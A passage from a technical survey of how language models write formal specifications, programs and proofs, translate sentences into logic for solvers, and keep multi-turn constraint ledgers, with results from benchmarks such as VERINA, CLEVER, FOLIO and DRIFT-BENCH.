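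Leoveanu-Condrei accepts that checks on meaning are limited by what the models can do. These checks also depend on the software around the model. *Veritas* (2026) ran one model inside different coding tools and compared the checks it wrote for agents' tasks. The checks' scores on κ*, the paper's measure of reliability, ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 on one benchmark and from −0.04 to 0.39 on another.

### Models that write the specification, the code and the proof

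In verifiable code generation, a model turns a description in ordinary language into a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Ye and colleagues built VERINA, a set of 189 such tasks in Lean. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. The table gives the best model's success rate.

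| Work | Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | o3 | 72.6 | 52.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 57.2 | 13.8 | 6.8 |

In both rows, models wrote correct programs far more often than correct specifications, though a specification may be only a few lines long. The rows cover different problems and languages, so they do not measure progress over time.

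A specification can be too weak, so that wrong programs satisfy it, or too strong, so that right programs violate it. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if only correct programs satisfy it and complete if all correct programs do. Xie and colleagues use the two words the other way round. To judge a model's postcondition Q′, VERINA compares it with a postcondition Q that people wrote or checked, for inputs x that meet the reference precondition P:

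- sound: for all x and y, if P(x) and Q′(x, y), then Q(x, y)
- complete: for all x and y, if P(x) and Q(x, y), then Q′(x, y)

Here y is the output. The specification "the output is in order" is complete by these definitions, because every correctly sorted list is in order. It is unsound, because the empty list is also in order but is not the sorted version of [3, 1, 3].

The implications run in the opposite direction for preconditions, because a looser precondition gives the program more inputs to handle. The function that deletes position k should require k to be less than the list's length. The precondition is unsound if a model writes "less than the length minus 1", because that excludes the last item. It is incomplete if the model writes "less than the length plus 1", because that allows a position that does not exist.

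VERINA's software first asks a model to prove these implications, but the proofs rarely succeed, so it falls back on tests. For example, deleting position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5], so a sound postcondition must reject [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. A specification usually passes because no test found a difference, so the 52.3% may include some specifications with errors that the tests missed.

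For the last column, Ye and colleagues required a proof that the model's program met the reference specification. If the model could use its own specification, it might restate its program as one and prove that the two match, so that any misreading of the task would be in both.

The proof rates are low partly because models had only one attempt. With error messages from Lean and 64 rounds of revision, the best proof rate on VERINA rose to 20.1%. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of the VERINA tasks when it received the reference specification and had to write the program and proof. VERINA's specifications set no limit on running time, and *P$^{3}$* notes that agents sometimes meet them with programs too slow to be practical. A program can also be correct even if the model fails to prove it. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models had repeated attempts at translated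 VERINA and CLEVER problems. The share of problems with a program that passed the tests approached 100%, while the share with a proof stayed well below that.

Other benchmarks supply the specification, so their higher scores don't measure whether models can write one. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications in Lean, Verus and Dafny, a language whose checker uses a solver to do much of the proving.

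| Language | Solved by at least one model (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2 | 67.5 |
| Verus | 44.3 | 30.9 |
| Lean | 26.8 | 17.9 |

Those models date from 2025, but newer results also depend heavily on the task. On classical algorithms, *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean for Gemini 3 Flash. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7% on a Dafny benchmark that supplied the program and specification and left out only the proof hints.

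Many of the specifications in the vericoding benchmark are translations by language models. A model compared each translation with its source to catch changes in meaning. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand, they still found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The proofs for those tasks were valid, but for a different task from the one intended.

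### Wrong specifications with valid proofs

The CLEVER benchmark of Thakur and colleagues tests a model's specification more strictly than VERINA does. For each of 161 problems, the model must first prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In 2025, no method completed both stages for more than one problem, which was to add two integers. The best result was three problems for the first stage alone and 14 for the second.

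Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to newer models that could run Lean as they worked. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 of them. Faults in the benchmark often prevented a higher score. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 hidden specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80 specifications, the writer expressed the condition incorrectly in Lean. The other errors were semantic, most often a misreading of the description, which affected 21 specifications. The most common Lean mistake was writing "and" in place of "if … then". Suppose a program should return the largest item of any non-empty list. Write N for "the list is non-empty" and L for "the result is the largest item". The condition should be N → L, which is true for the empty list whatever the program returns. N ∧ L is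 false for the empty list, so no program can satisfy it.

An impossible condition blocks the proof, but a condition that is too weak often doesn't. Claude proved its programs correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. Sosso and colleagues found that trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. Comparing two specifications of the same problem exposed more.

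That comparison can also succeed when the two specifications are about different things. CLEVER's equivalence theorem is that, for every program f, f meets specification A on all inputs if and only if f meets specification B on all inputs. If no program can meet either one, both sides are false for every f, so the theorem is true. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, an example of a program that meets it.

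A specification can also fail the comparison without being wrong. In 13 problems the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the hidden one. They most often disagreed about inputs at the edge of what the description covered. Asking Claude for every acceptable reading helped little. Claude produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 were equivalent to the hidden specification.

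Sosso and colleagues report that Claude wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, although only 67 passed CLEVER's test. The higher number is less certain because it relies on Claude's own judgment of which readings are defensible. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgments, but CLEVER's creators did not confirm them.

Xie and colleagues looked for weak specifications by altering correct programs and outputs to produce wrong results, then checking whether the postconditions accepted them. They did this for every postcondition they could convert into executable code and found 60 that were incomplete. One accepted −9 and −8 as the answer to a problem that requires the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent.

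The method needs a trustworthy source of correct answers. Xie and colleagues used reference programs that LeetCode and Codeforces, the sites that published the problems, had already run against their own hidden tests. In the refund example, a model that produced test answers from its misread rule would label the refusal as correct, so the faulty postcondition would pass.

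## Translation into logic for a solver

A language model can translate a problem into logic and leave the reasoning to a solver. Each symbol keeps one meaning during the inference, because the solver works only with the symbols. A word can still change its meaning while the model is translating the problem.

### From three sentences to an answer

Suppose we want to know whether the third of these sentences follows from the other two:

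1. The shop refunds every late order.
2. Order 12 is late.
3. The shop refunds order 12.

The model first declares its vocabulary. It writes o for order 12, Late(x) for "x arrived after the promised date" and Refund(x) for "the shop refunds x". It then translates each sentence:

- ∀x (Late(x) → Refund(x))
- Late(o)
- Refund(o)

The solver now runs two tests. It first adds the denial of the conclusion, ¬Refund(o), to the premises. The rule about late orders applies to order 12, so Late(o) gives Refund(o), which contradicts the denial. The set is unsatisfiable, and the conclusion therefore follows. The solver then adds the conclusion itself to the premises, to find out whether they rule it out. The two results together determine the answer:

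| Premises with the conclusion denied | Premises with the conclusion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | True |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | False |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Uncertain |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other |

The last row matters because contradictory premises imply every statement, so a system that ran only the first test would answer "true" to any question. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) warn in *NL2Logic* that a mistranslation can make the premises contradictory, and they advise checking the premises separately.

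### One notion with two names, or two with one

Suppose the second sentence had been "Order 12 is overdue" and the model had translated it as Overdue(o). A person would take "overdue" and "late" to mean the same thing here, but nothing in the formulas connects them. The premises allow a situation in which order 12 is overdue, is not late and gets no refund, so the solver returns "uncertain" and we lose a valid inference. To recover the inference, the translator has to use one predicate for both words or add the premise ∀x (Overdue(x) → Late(x)).

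Suppose the second sentence were "Order 12 is late, because the customer hasn't paid for it yet". If the model translates this as Late(o), the solver receives the same three formulas as in the original problem and again returns "true". But the shop's rule is about late deliveries, so the shop owes nothing. The proof is valid for the formulas, as it was when the "man" syllogism used a single symbol.

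Splitting one notion into two predicates can only lose conclusions, because any proof that works with two names still works after we replace both with one. For the same reason, merging two notions into one predicate can only add conclusions. A user may notice that splitting produces too many answers of "uncertain", but is less likely to notice a wrong "true" caused by merging, because it comes with a proof.

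Published translations contain many notions split across unconnected symbols. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, describe a model that writes both Dog and CuteDog without stating that every cute dog is a dog. Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, found a translation of a problem about the SAT, the American college admissions test, that used SAT in most sentences and SAT2016 in the last one. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls such splitting "symbol drift". It introduces a test that rewrites existing problems with synonyms and paraphrases, and reports that models then give equivalent expressions different symbols, which stops the solver from reaching the conclusion.

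### Logic-LM and LINC

The method goes back to two systems from 2023, Logic-LM by Pan and colleagues and LINC by Olausson and colleagues. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes Logic-LM as translating a problem into a symbolic program, running a solver and then refining the translation, and LINC as using first-order logic and a theorem prover. To handle faulty translations, LINC asks the model for ten translations, runs the prover on each, discards those the prover cannot read and takes the most common answer among the rest.

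The early gains were uneven. *SymbolLKG* (2026) lists an average of 74.5% for Logic-LM over five benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for ordinary chain of thought. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives several of the same figures for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Logic-LM scored 12.4 points higher than chain of thought on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, but 15.6 points lower on ProntoQA, which consists of simple rules about invented creatures. Chain of thought was already right on 98.8% of the ProntoQA problems, so a solver could add little, and translation errors lowered the score.

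### Swapped nouns

Using a solver for the inference should at least make a system less sensitive to a problem's subject matter. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 81 problems from FOLIO, a partly expert-written dataset in which each conclusion is true, false or uncertain given its premises. Other researchers had made a second version of each problem by replacing the main nouns with implausible ones, without changing the logic or the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the original nouns before the arrow and the replacements after it.

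| Model | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points in every case, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Chain of thought's accuracy fell by 26 points with Mistral and 20 with Llama, but it still beat LINC with every model, including on the swapped problems. On the full FOLIO validation set of 204 problems, chain of thought led by 3 to 20 points.

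LINC often answered "uncertain" when a problem had a definite answer. Bansal and colleagues attribute some of these errors to overlapping predicates such as Dog and CuteDog, and we would expect this kind of error when one notion is split into two predicates. Their test doesn't measure how often rewording causes such splits, because it replaces a swapped noun everywhere in the problem. A problem that says "late" in one sentence and "overdue" in the next is a different and probably harder test for the translator.

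### Formulas that run but mean the wrong thing

A translation has to satisfy the solver's grammar before it can produce any answer. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, separate this requirement from the rest with a simple product:

overall accuracy = share of translations that run × share of those that give the right answer

The product helps to interpret an experiment by Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*. It used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote down relevant facts, a model translated them into rules, and a solver called Clingo derived the answer. One version of the system masked every token that would break Clingo's grammar. The share of questions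 with no answer fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, but accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 54.5%. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the figures break down as follows:

| Method | Answered (%) | Right among those (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, no grammar | 82.2 | 59.0 | 48.5 |
| Solver, grammar enforced | 98.5 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Chain of thought, no solver | 99.4 | 61.0 | 60.6 |

Enforcing the grammar produced more answers, but a smaller share of them were right. The grammar may not explain the difference alone, because the version that used it also translated with a different model, one trained on code. Still, both solver versions did worse than plain chain of thought.

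Chen attributes the remaining gap to translations that run but misstate the facts. For example, one premise may use "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver cannot compare. Missing premises may also explain part of the gap. A model that reasons in prose can answer "no" about Pollock without writing down when he lived, but a solver cannot derive that answer unless the translation includes his dates.

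Error messages can make the problem worse. When Bansal and colleagues sent the prover's messages back to the model for up to three repairs, more translations ran but accuracy fell. They note that Pan and colleagues had observed the same with Logic-LM. A message about an unbalanced bracket or a predicate with the wrong number of arguments identifies a syntax error, which the model can fix by changing what the formula means.

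A solver can reach the right answer from a wrong formula. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B, a small recent model, to translate logic puzzles into formulas for a solver. The training rewarded formulas that were logically equivalent to a reference translation. The trained model answered 97.2% of the puzzles correctly, and 94.0% of its translations were equivalent to the reference. Without the reward for equivalence, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%, so the model must have answered at least 10.6% of the puzzles correctly from translations that were not equivalent to the reference.

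A training example from Vishwanadha and colleagues shows how this happens. According to the problem, the original SAT was not aligned with what high schools teach, but the 2016 version was adjusted to be closer to it. The question is whether the SAT has been better aligned since 2016. One translation contains these two premises and this conclusion:

- ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ ¬Aligned(x))
- ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x))
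- therefore ∀x (IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x))

The top line should mean that if something is an original SAT, it is not aligned. Instead, it means that everything is an SAT and nothing is aligned. The conclusion covers everything introduced in 2016, whether or not it is an SAT, so it follows only because of that absurd premise. The prover returns "true", which matches the dataset's label, so the translation went into the training data as a good one. Vishwanadha and colleagues acknowledge that a correct label does not guarantee a correct translation.

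### The choice of formal language

Most problems can be written in more than one formal language, and the choice affects how well models translate them. Beiser and colleagues compared four languages. Two are notations for first-order logic, the usual mathematical one and the one used by NLTK, a Python library. A program converts the mathematical notation into NLTK's, so both versions go to the same prover. The other two, Pyke and answer set programming, are logic programming languages, in which a problem consists of rules and facts. Pyke's rules are similar to "if … then" statements, and Clingo runs answer set programs.

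Seven models translated problems from ProntoQA and ProofWriter with eight styles of prompt. Averaged over all of these, the results were:

| Formal language | Right overall (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, mathematical notation | 65.3 | 2.5 |
| First-order logic, NLTK notation | 60.4 | 2.9 |
| Answer set programming | 53.9 | 2.9 |
| Pyke | 45.8 | 2.8 |

The two notations for first-order logic can express the same things, so the 5-point gap between them, if it is more than chance, must come from how models handle the notation. The ranking of the languages changes from model to model. Answer set programming had the highest average with DeepSeek-R1, at 88.8%, but averaged 6.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, against 54.9% for NLTK notation, so a developer would have to test the languages with the model that will do the translating.

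A language must also be able to express the problem. Beiser and colleagues left both logic programming languages out of their tests on FOLIO because its problems need concepts from classical logic that standard logic programming can hardly encode. Answer set programming is good at handling rules with exceptions, such as "orders ship on Monday unless the customer asks for a later date", where a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In first-order logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the translator has to write out every exception.

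### Declaring predicates before writing formulas

Split names cause so many failures that an obvious repair is to fix the vocabulary before translating. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, trained four small models to list their predicates and then write the formulas. When a model did both in one pass, it sometimes repeated one predicate until it ran out of tokens. They therefore split the work into two calls. In the first, the model writes the list and the software stops it. In the second, the model receives the problem again with the list and writes the formulas.

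They measured how well the formulas kept to the list with a quantity called coverage:

coverage = (predicates both declared and used) / (all predicates used)

The split raised coverage by up to 16 points on datasets the models had not trained on. Accuracy improved in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 64.4% on ProntoQA but fell from 40.4% to 38.4% on FOLIO.

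The list also lets software find a predicate with an inconsistent number of arguments, such as Likes(x, y) in one formula and Likes(x) in another. In a further test, a small model corrected such errors in the list before translation began, which improved the results somewhat. But coverage doesn't measure whether the list is right. A model that declares and uses both Late and Overdue for the same condition has 100% coverage, as does one that declares Late once and uses it for both deliveries and payments. Thatikonda and colleagues accept that a consistent vocabulary doesn't ensure that the formulas mean what the sentences mean, and that parsers and provers cannot detect errors of meaning.

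### Building the formula as a tree

Putra and colleagues divide the work inside each sentence. Their system, NL2Logic, builds a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a formula fit together, and proceeds as follows:

1. A model decides whether the sentence states a single fact, begins with a quantifier such as "all", or joins clauses with a word such as "and", "or" or "not".
2. It identifies only this outermost structure and rewrites the parts as separate sentences.
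3. The system applies the same steps to each part until only single facts remain.
4. An ordinary program goes through the finished tree twice, declaring every symbol the first time and writing the solver's code the second time.

Because a program writes the code, about 99% of the formulas run with the larger models. But on FOLIO, none of the 13 models got more than 40% of answers right with NL2Logic, while guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Compared with a method that masks tokens with a grammar, NL2Logic did better with small models, whose formulas seldom ran without it, and worse with two larger ones. Gemma 2 27B scored 61% with the grammar and 40% with NL2Logic. NL2Logic did much better on ProofWriter, which has more regular sentences. When Putra and colleagues used it to replace Logic-LM's own translator, Qwen2.5 7B's score on ProofWriter rose from 8% to 90%.

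One of their illustrations contains the kind of error that a tree cannot prevent. The sentence says that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or a non-student who is aware of it. The printed formula is:

- (Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))

This has the right structure, but both halves reverse who is aware. Putra and colleagues themselves list words with a hidden "not", such as "unaware" and "unable", as a common source of errors.

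Translating one sentence at a time also leaves the naming problem unsolved. If one sentence calls John the father of Alice and another calls him her parent, NL2Logic produces two unrelated predicates. It has the model reduce words to their base form, which helps with "drinks" and "drank" but not with words that differ in meaning.

### Translating the whole problem at once

Vishwanadha and colleagues instead trained models on entire problems, so that the translator has all the sentences available when it picks a name. Models produced 30 translations for each problem in FOLIO's training set. The prover labeled each one, and training then favored translations whose label matched the right answer over those that gave a wrong answer or did not run.

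On FOLIO's validation set, the trained Qwen2.5 14B produced the right label 70.2% of the time, compared with 60.8% before training and 64.0% for GPT-4. Its syntax error rate fell from 9.8% to 4.6%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4. Results from GPT-3.5 allow a rough comparison between translating whole problems, which gave the right label 51.8% of the time, and translating sentence by sentence, which did so 6.9% of the time. However, 84.3% of the sentence-by-sentence attempts didn't run at all, so the difference reflects more than consistent naming.

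The smaller trained models made fewer syntax errors but not fewer errors of meaning. Vishwanadha and colleagues sorted the failures by hand and found 14 syntax errors for Llama 3 8B, against 36 for LINC with GPT-3.5, but 15 mistakes about information that the text states explicitly, against 13 for LINC. The training data may contribute, since a translation like the one about the SAT earns the same reward as a faithful one.

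### Leaving ambiguous sentences in prose

A translator could also skip sentences it can't translate well. In the method of Li and colleagues, a filter picks out sentences with a clear logical form, such as those with "if", "or" or "all". A model translates them, and in a second check, a model accepts a formula only if it is confident that the formula means the same as the sentence. Everything else stays in prose. The model then works backward from the conclusion, looking for support among the formulas and sentences.

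With GPT-4, this selective translation scored on average 7.2 points higher than leaving everything in prose and 4.7 points higher than translating everything. On average, only 15.7% of the text stayed in prose, with 2.7% for the ordering puzzles and 37.0% for AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions where translation is hardest. On ProntoQA, whose sentences all follow a few patterns, full translation scored 1.7 points higher than selective translation.

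This method can't use a solver, because solvers can't read prose. The language model carries out the inference instead, so a term can again change its meaning from one step to the next. A wrong formula can also pass the check if the model misreads the sentence the same way both times.

### What a solver adds to a strong model

As models get better at reasoning, they gain less from handing it to a solver. Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Logic-LM's average rose from 74.7% to 80.9%, the smallest gain among the methods with reported averages, because better reasoning does little to improve translation into logic. With DeepSeek-R1, plain chain of thought overtook Logic-LM. On ProntoQA, it scored 99.6%, compared with 84.2% for Logic-LM.

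Beiser and colleagues found a similar pattern in the best result for each method. With GPT-4o mini, the best solver run got 100% right and the best chain-of-thought run got 84%. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 99.8% and 99.0%. Even that small lead may come from choosing the solver's best result from many more runs.

Hard puzzles are an exception. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models wrote answer set programs and revised them using the solver's feedback. Average accuracy was 51.3% for the models alone and 78.0% with the solver. On a benchmark of Sudoku puzzles, it rose from 8.4% to 59.8%. Such puzzles suit a solver well because they require a long search but use few words whose meaning could shift. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, both from 2025, so the results do not show how much a solver would help GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of 2026.

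A solver can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it produces a derivation that people can audit. A reader who doubts the answer about order 12 can look up what Late means and compare each formula with its sentence. This check only helps if the solver produced the answer. In tests on legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) let models reason over their own first-order formulas and compared their answers with Z3's. Several models scored highest in this condition, but their answers still differed from what the formulas implied, so formulas printed beside a model's own answer may not justify it.

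### Checking answers against a policy

Companies can use the same method to check what a chatbot tells customers. Amazon offers Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. According to *VERAFI* (2025), these checks use a language model to turn a written policy into formal rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input format for solvers. Each rule also has a version in ordinary language, so a person can compare it with the original policy.

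Any mathematical guarantee from such a product covers only the step from the formulas to the verdict. If the formal rule counts the 30 days for a refund from purchase instead of delivery, the solver will approve a chatbot's wrong answer and reject a right one. The chatbot's answer must also be translated into logic. If it says that an order is "late", the translation has to settle whether the delivery or the payment is late before the solver can apply any rule. A vendor's accuracy figure would have to include both translations to reflect how often the verdict is right.

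Cloud access policies don't need the first of these translations, because administrators already write them in a formal language, but it can be hard to tell what a policy allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain such policies fluently but cannot reason about them precisely, even when judged against their own explanations. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, derives an exact description of the permitted requests from the policy, then has a language model simplify it. The tool measures how closely the simpler version matches the policy by counting requests, and shows the exact description instead if the match falls below a threshold set by the user. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of checking a policy change.

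## A record of commitments checked at every turn

A company can write its refund policy before any customer talks to the chatbot. But in an ordinary conversation, requirements arrive one message at a time, and every answer has to satisfy all of them. A solver can check this only if the system keeps a record of the constraints accepted so far.

### Testing the ledger and then the answer

Kawada built such a system for scheduling, seating and logic puzzles. On each turn, it works through these steps:

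1. A language model reads the user's new message and proposes a complete answer, such as a timetable.
2. An extraction step reads the message and the answer, and writes the newly introduced constraints in a formal vocabulary.
3. The system adds these constraints to the ledger, leaving out duplicates.
4. Z3 tests whether the ledger is satisfiable.
5. Z3 tests whether the answer is compatible with the ledger.

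Write L for the ledger and A for the answer expressed as formulas, such as "Bob is on Monday". L ∪ A is the set that contains everything in both. The two failures are then:

- contradiction: L is unsatisfiable
- satisfiable drift: L is satisfiable, but L ∪ A is unsatisfiable

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cara each need a different day from Monday to Wednesday.

| Turn | New constraint | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Ledger | Answer |
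|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob is not on Tuesday | Bob, Ann, Cara | Satisfiable | Compatible |
| 2 | Ann comes before Cara | Bob, Ann, Cara | Satisfiable | Compatible |
| 3 | Cara is on Wednesday | Ann, Bob, Cara | Satisfiable | Drift |

The last timetable meets the two newest constraints but puts Bob on Tuesday. The ledger is still satisfiable, because the timetable from turn 2 meets all three constraints.

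### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets and repair

Suppose the user now adds "Ann is on Monday". With Cara on Wednesday, only Tuesday is left for Bob, so the ledger becomes unsatisfiable. To locate the conflict, the system looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set U of constraints from the ledger such that:

- U is unsatisfiable
- every proper subset of U is satisfiable

Here U contains "Bob is not on Tuesday", "Cara is on Wednesday" and "Ann is on Monday". Dropping any one of them makes a timetable possible. "Ann comes before Cara" is not in U, because the other three conflict without it. U does not determine which constraint to give up, and in a real conversation that choice would be the user's.

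Kawada's repair method, MUS-Repair, takes its name from these subsets. When a test fails, or the answer is incomplete or malformed, the model gets a message describing the type of failure and tries again, up to twice. The message includes a minimal unsatisfiable subset only if the ledger itself is unsatisfiable. For Bob's timetable, the message would report a conflict with the ledger but not name the broken constraint. As a future improvement, Kawada proposes listing each constraint that the answer violates.

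### Results on DRIFT-BENCH

The benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, has 816 test problems of four to ten turns, with one to three new constraints per turn. An answer is right if it satisfies everything the user has asked for so far, so a problem can have several right answers. The table shows the percentage of turns on which each of four open-weight models gave a right answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Ledger without repair | MUS-Repair |
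|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 |

MUS-Repair beat the best alternative by 1.8 to 15.0 points. Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b did worse when shown a ledger without repair than when they answered directly. Kawada suspects that the ledger, which can run to 3,000 tokens, draws the model's attention away from the problem.

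Repair did not stop accuracy from falling as conversations grew longer. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Satisfiable drift made up 98% to 100% of the errors that remained after repair. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves but fail to retain what they have accepted.

### What the drift figure measures

The benchmark's design makes contradictions rare. The problem generator accepts a new constraint only if it is compatible with all earlier ones, so a ledger that records the user's constraints correctly is always satisfiable. A contradiction can come only from an extraction error, such as a mistranslated constraint. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models would contradict themselves in conversations where users make incompatible requests.

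Repair removed few contradictions because there were few to begin with. In the order of the table, the four models triggered the alarm for an unsatisfiable ledger 1, 212, 2 and 4 times, while each triggered the alarm for a conflict between answer and ledger between 5,300 and 12,089 times. The models hardly ever received a minimal unsatisfiable subset, so the gains must come mostly from telling the models that an answer had failed and giving them another attempt, which the other three methods did not allow.

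Drift and accuracy also use different standards, since drift is measured against the ledger and accuracy against the user's actual constraints. If the extraction step misses a constraint, a wrong answer can still agree with the ledger, and if it adds a false one, a right answer can contradict the ledger.

Kawada classifies all the remaining errors, for every model, as drift or contradiction. The paper's counts of alarms don't quite support this. With gpt-oss-20b, answers conflicted with the ledger at some point in 2,402 turns, and a third of those turns ended with a right answer. That leaves about 1,602 wrong answers, but the breakdown lists 1,774 cases of drift. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures are about 1,947 and 2,115. Kawada may have counted every wrong answer with a satisfiable ledger as drift. On the lower counts, drift would account for at most 90% of the remaining errors for gpt-oss-20b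 and 92% for gpt-oss-120b, and would still be by far the most common kind.

Forgetting is harder to establish, because a wrong answer doesn't show what caused it. One transcript does look like a case of forgetting. The user puts Karen in seat 3 on turn one, and Qwen3 8B, answering directly, puts her in seat 4 on turn four. In another, the model goes wrong on the first turn, when there is nothing to forget. Finley's pet must come before Drew's, and the model gives Finley a bird and Drew a dog. Bird comes before dog alphabetically, but not in the puzzle's list of pets (cat, dog, bird, fish).

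Some errors are probably failures to solve the puzzle. With repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling turns right but only 36.3% of seating turns, even though scheduling problems end with slightly more constraints on average. Seating people around a table is harder because moving one person can break several constraints at once.

The fall from 93% to 40% is similarly ambiguous. As with the longer programs in PLSemanticsBench, accuracy can fall even at a constant error rate, because later turns have more constraints to satisfy. If a model had a 93% chance of satisfying each turn's constraints, independently of the others, it would have only a 48% chance of satisfying the constraints from all ten turns.

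Conversation length seems to matter on its own. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations with constraints on style and format, using another model as judge. When a single constraint applied throughout, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% with three constraints given at the start and by 63% with three introduced one after another. After the third constraint was added, the models did worse than in conversations that had started with all three. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, fell by 25% when the constraints were given together and by 40% when they were given separately.

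### Contradictions across related questions

Whether an error counts as drift or contradiction depends on what the system records in its ledger. If it had recorded Bob's Tuesday slot as a commitment, the same error would have made the ledger unsatisfiable and counted as a contradiction. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) records each answer and finds that contradictions are common.

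Their benchmark has 390 case files, each a set of premises with groups of about five related questions. For each statement, the model must decide whether the premises entail it, contradict it or leave it unknown. With P for the premises and cᵢ for the commitment from answer i, the record after t answers is:

Bₜ = P ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₜ

"Entailed" adds the statement to the record, "contradicted" adds its denial, and "unknown" adds nothing. If Bₜ is unsatisfiable, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of commitments that clash given the premises. It works like the subsets in MUS-Repair but need not be minimal. The model then proposes a repair of one of three kinds:

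- Flip: change the current answer, for example from "entailed" to "unknown".
- Soften: keep the current answer but weaken the formula extracted from it.
- Retract: withdraw or weaken earlier commitments in the core.

The system accepts only repairs that make the record satisfiable. It ranks these first by how few earlier commitments they withdraw, then by whether they keep the current answer, then by how simple their formulas are. This ranking comes from belief revision theory, which studies how to absorb conflicting information while giving up as little as possible. If two repair attempts fail, the system changes the current answer to "unknown".

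Suppose the only premise is that a parcel travels by truck or by plane but not both. The model answers "entailed" to "it travels by truck" and later to "it travels by plane". Changing the later answer to "unknown" makes the record consistent. The truck answer is still wrong, because the premise doesn't settle that question either, but the preference for keeping earlier commitments leaves it unchanged. Restoring consistency therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers, although correct answers are always consistent with one another if the premises are.

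Across five models, the share of question groups with consistent answers rose from between 46% and 56% to between 88% and 94%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 56% to 94%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The averages for different versions of the system show where the gain came from:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistent groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No solver | 77 | 52 |
| Solver check, with clashing answers changed to "unknown" | 78 | 84 |
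| Repair without the unsatisfiable core | 79 | 88 |
| Repair with the unsatisfiable core | 81 | 91 |

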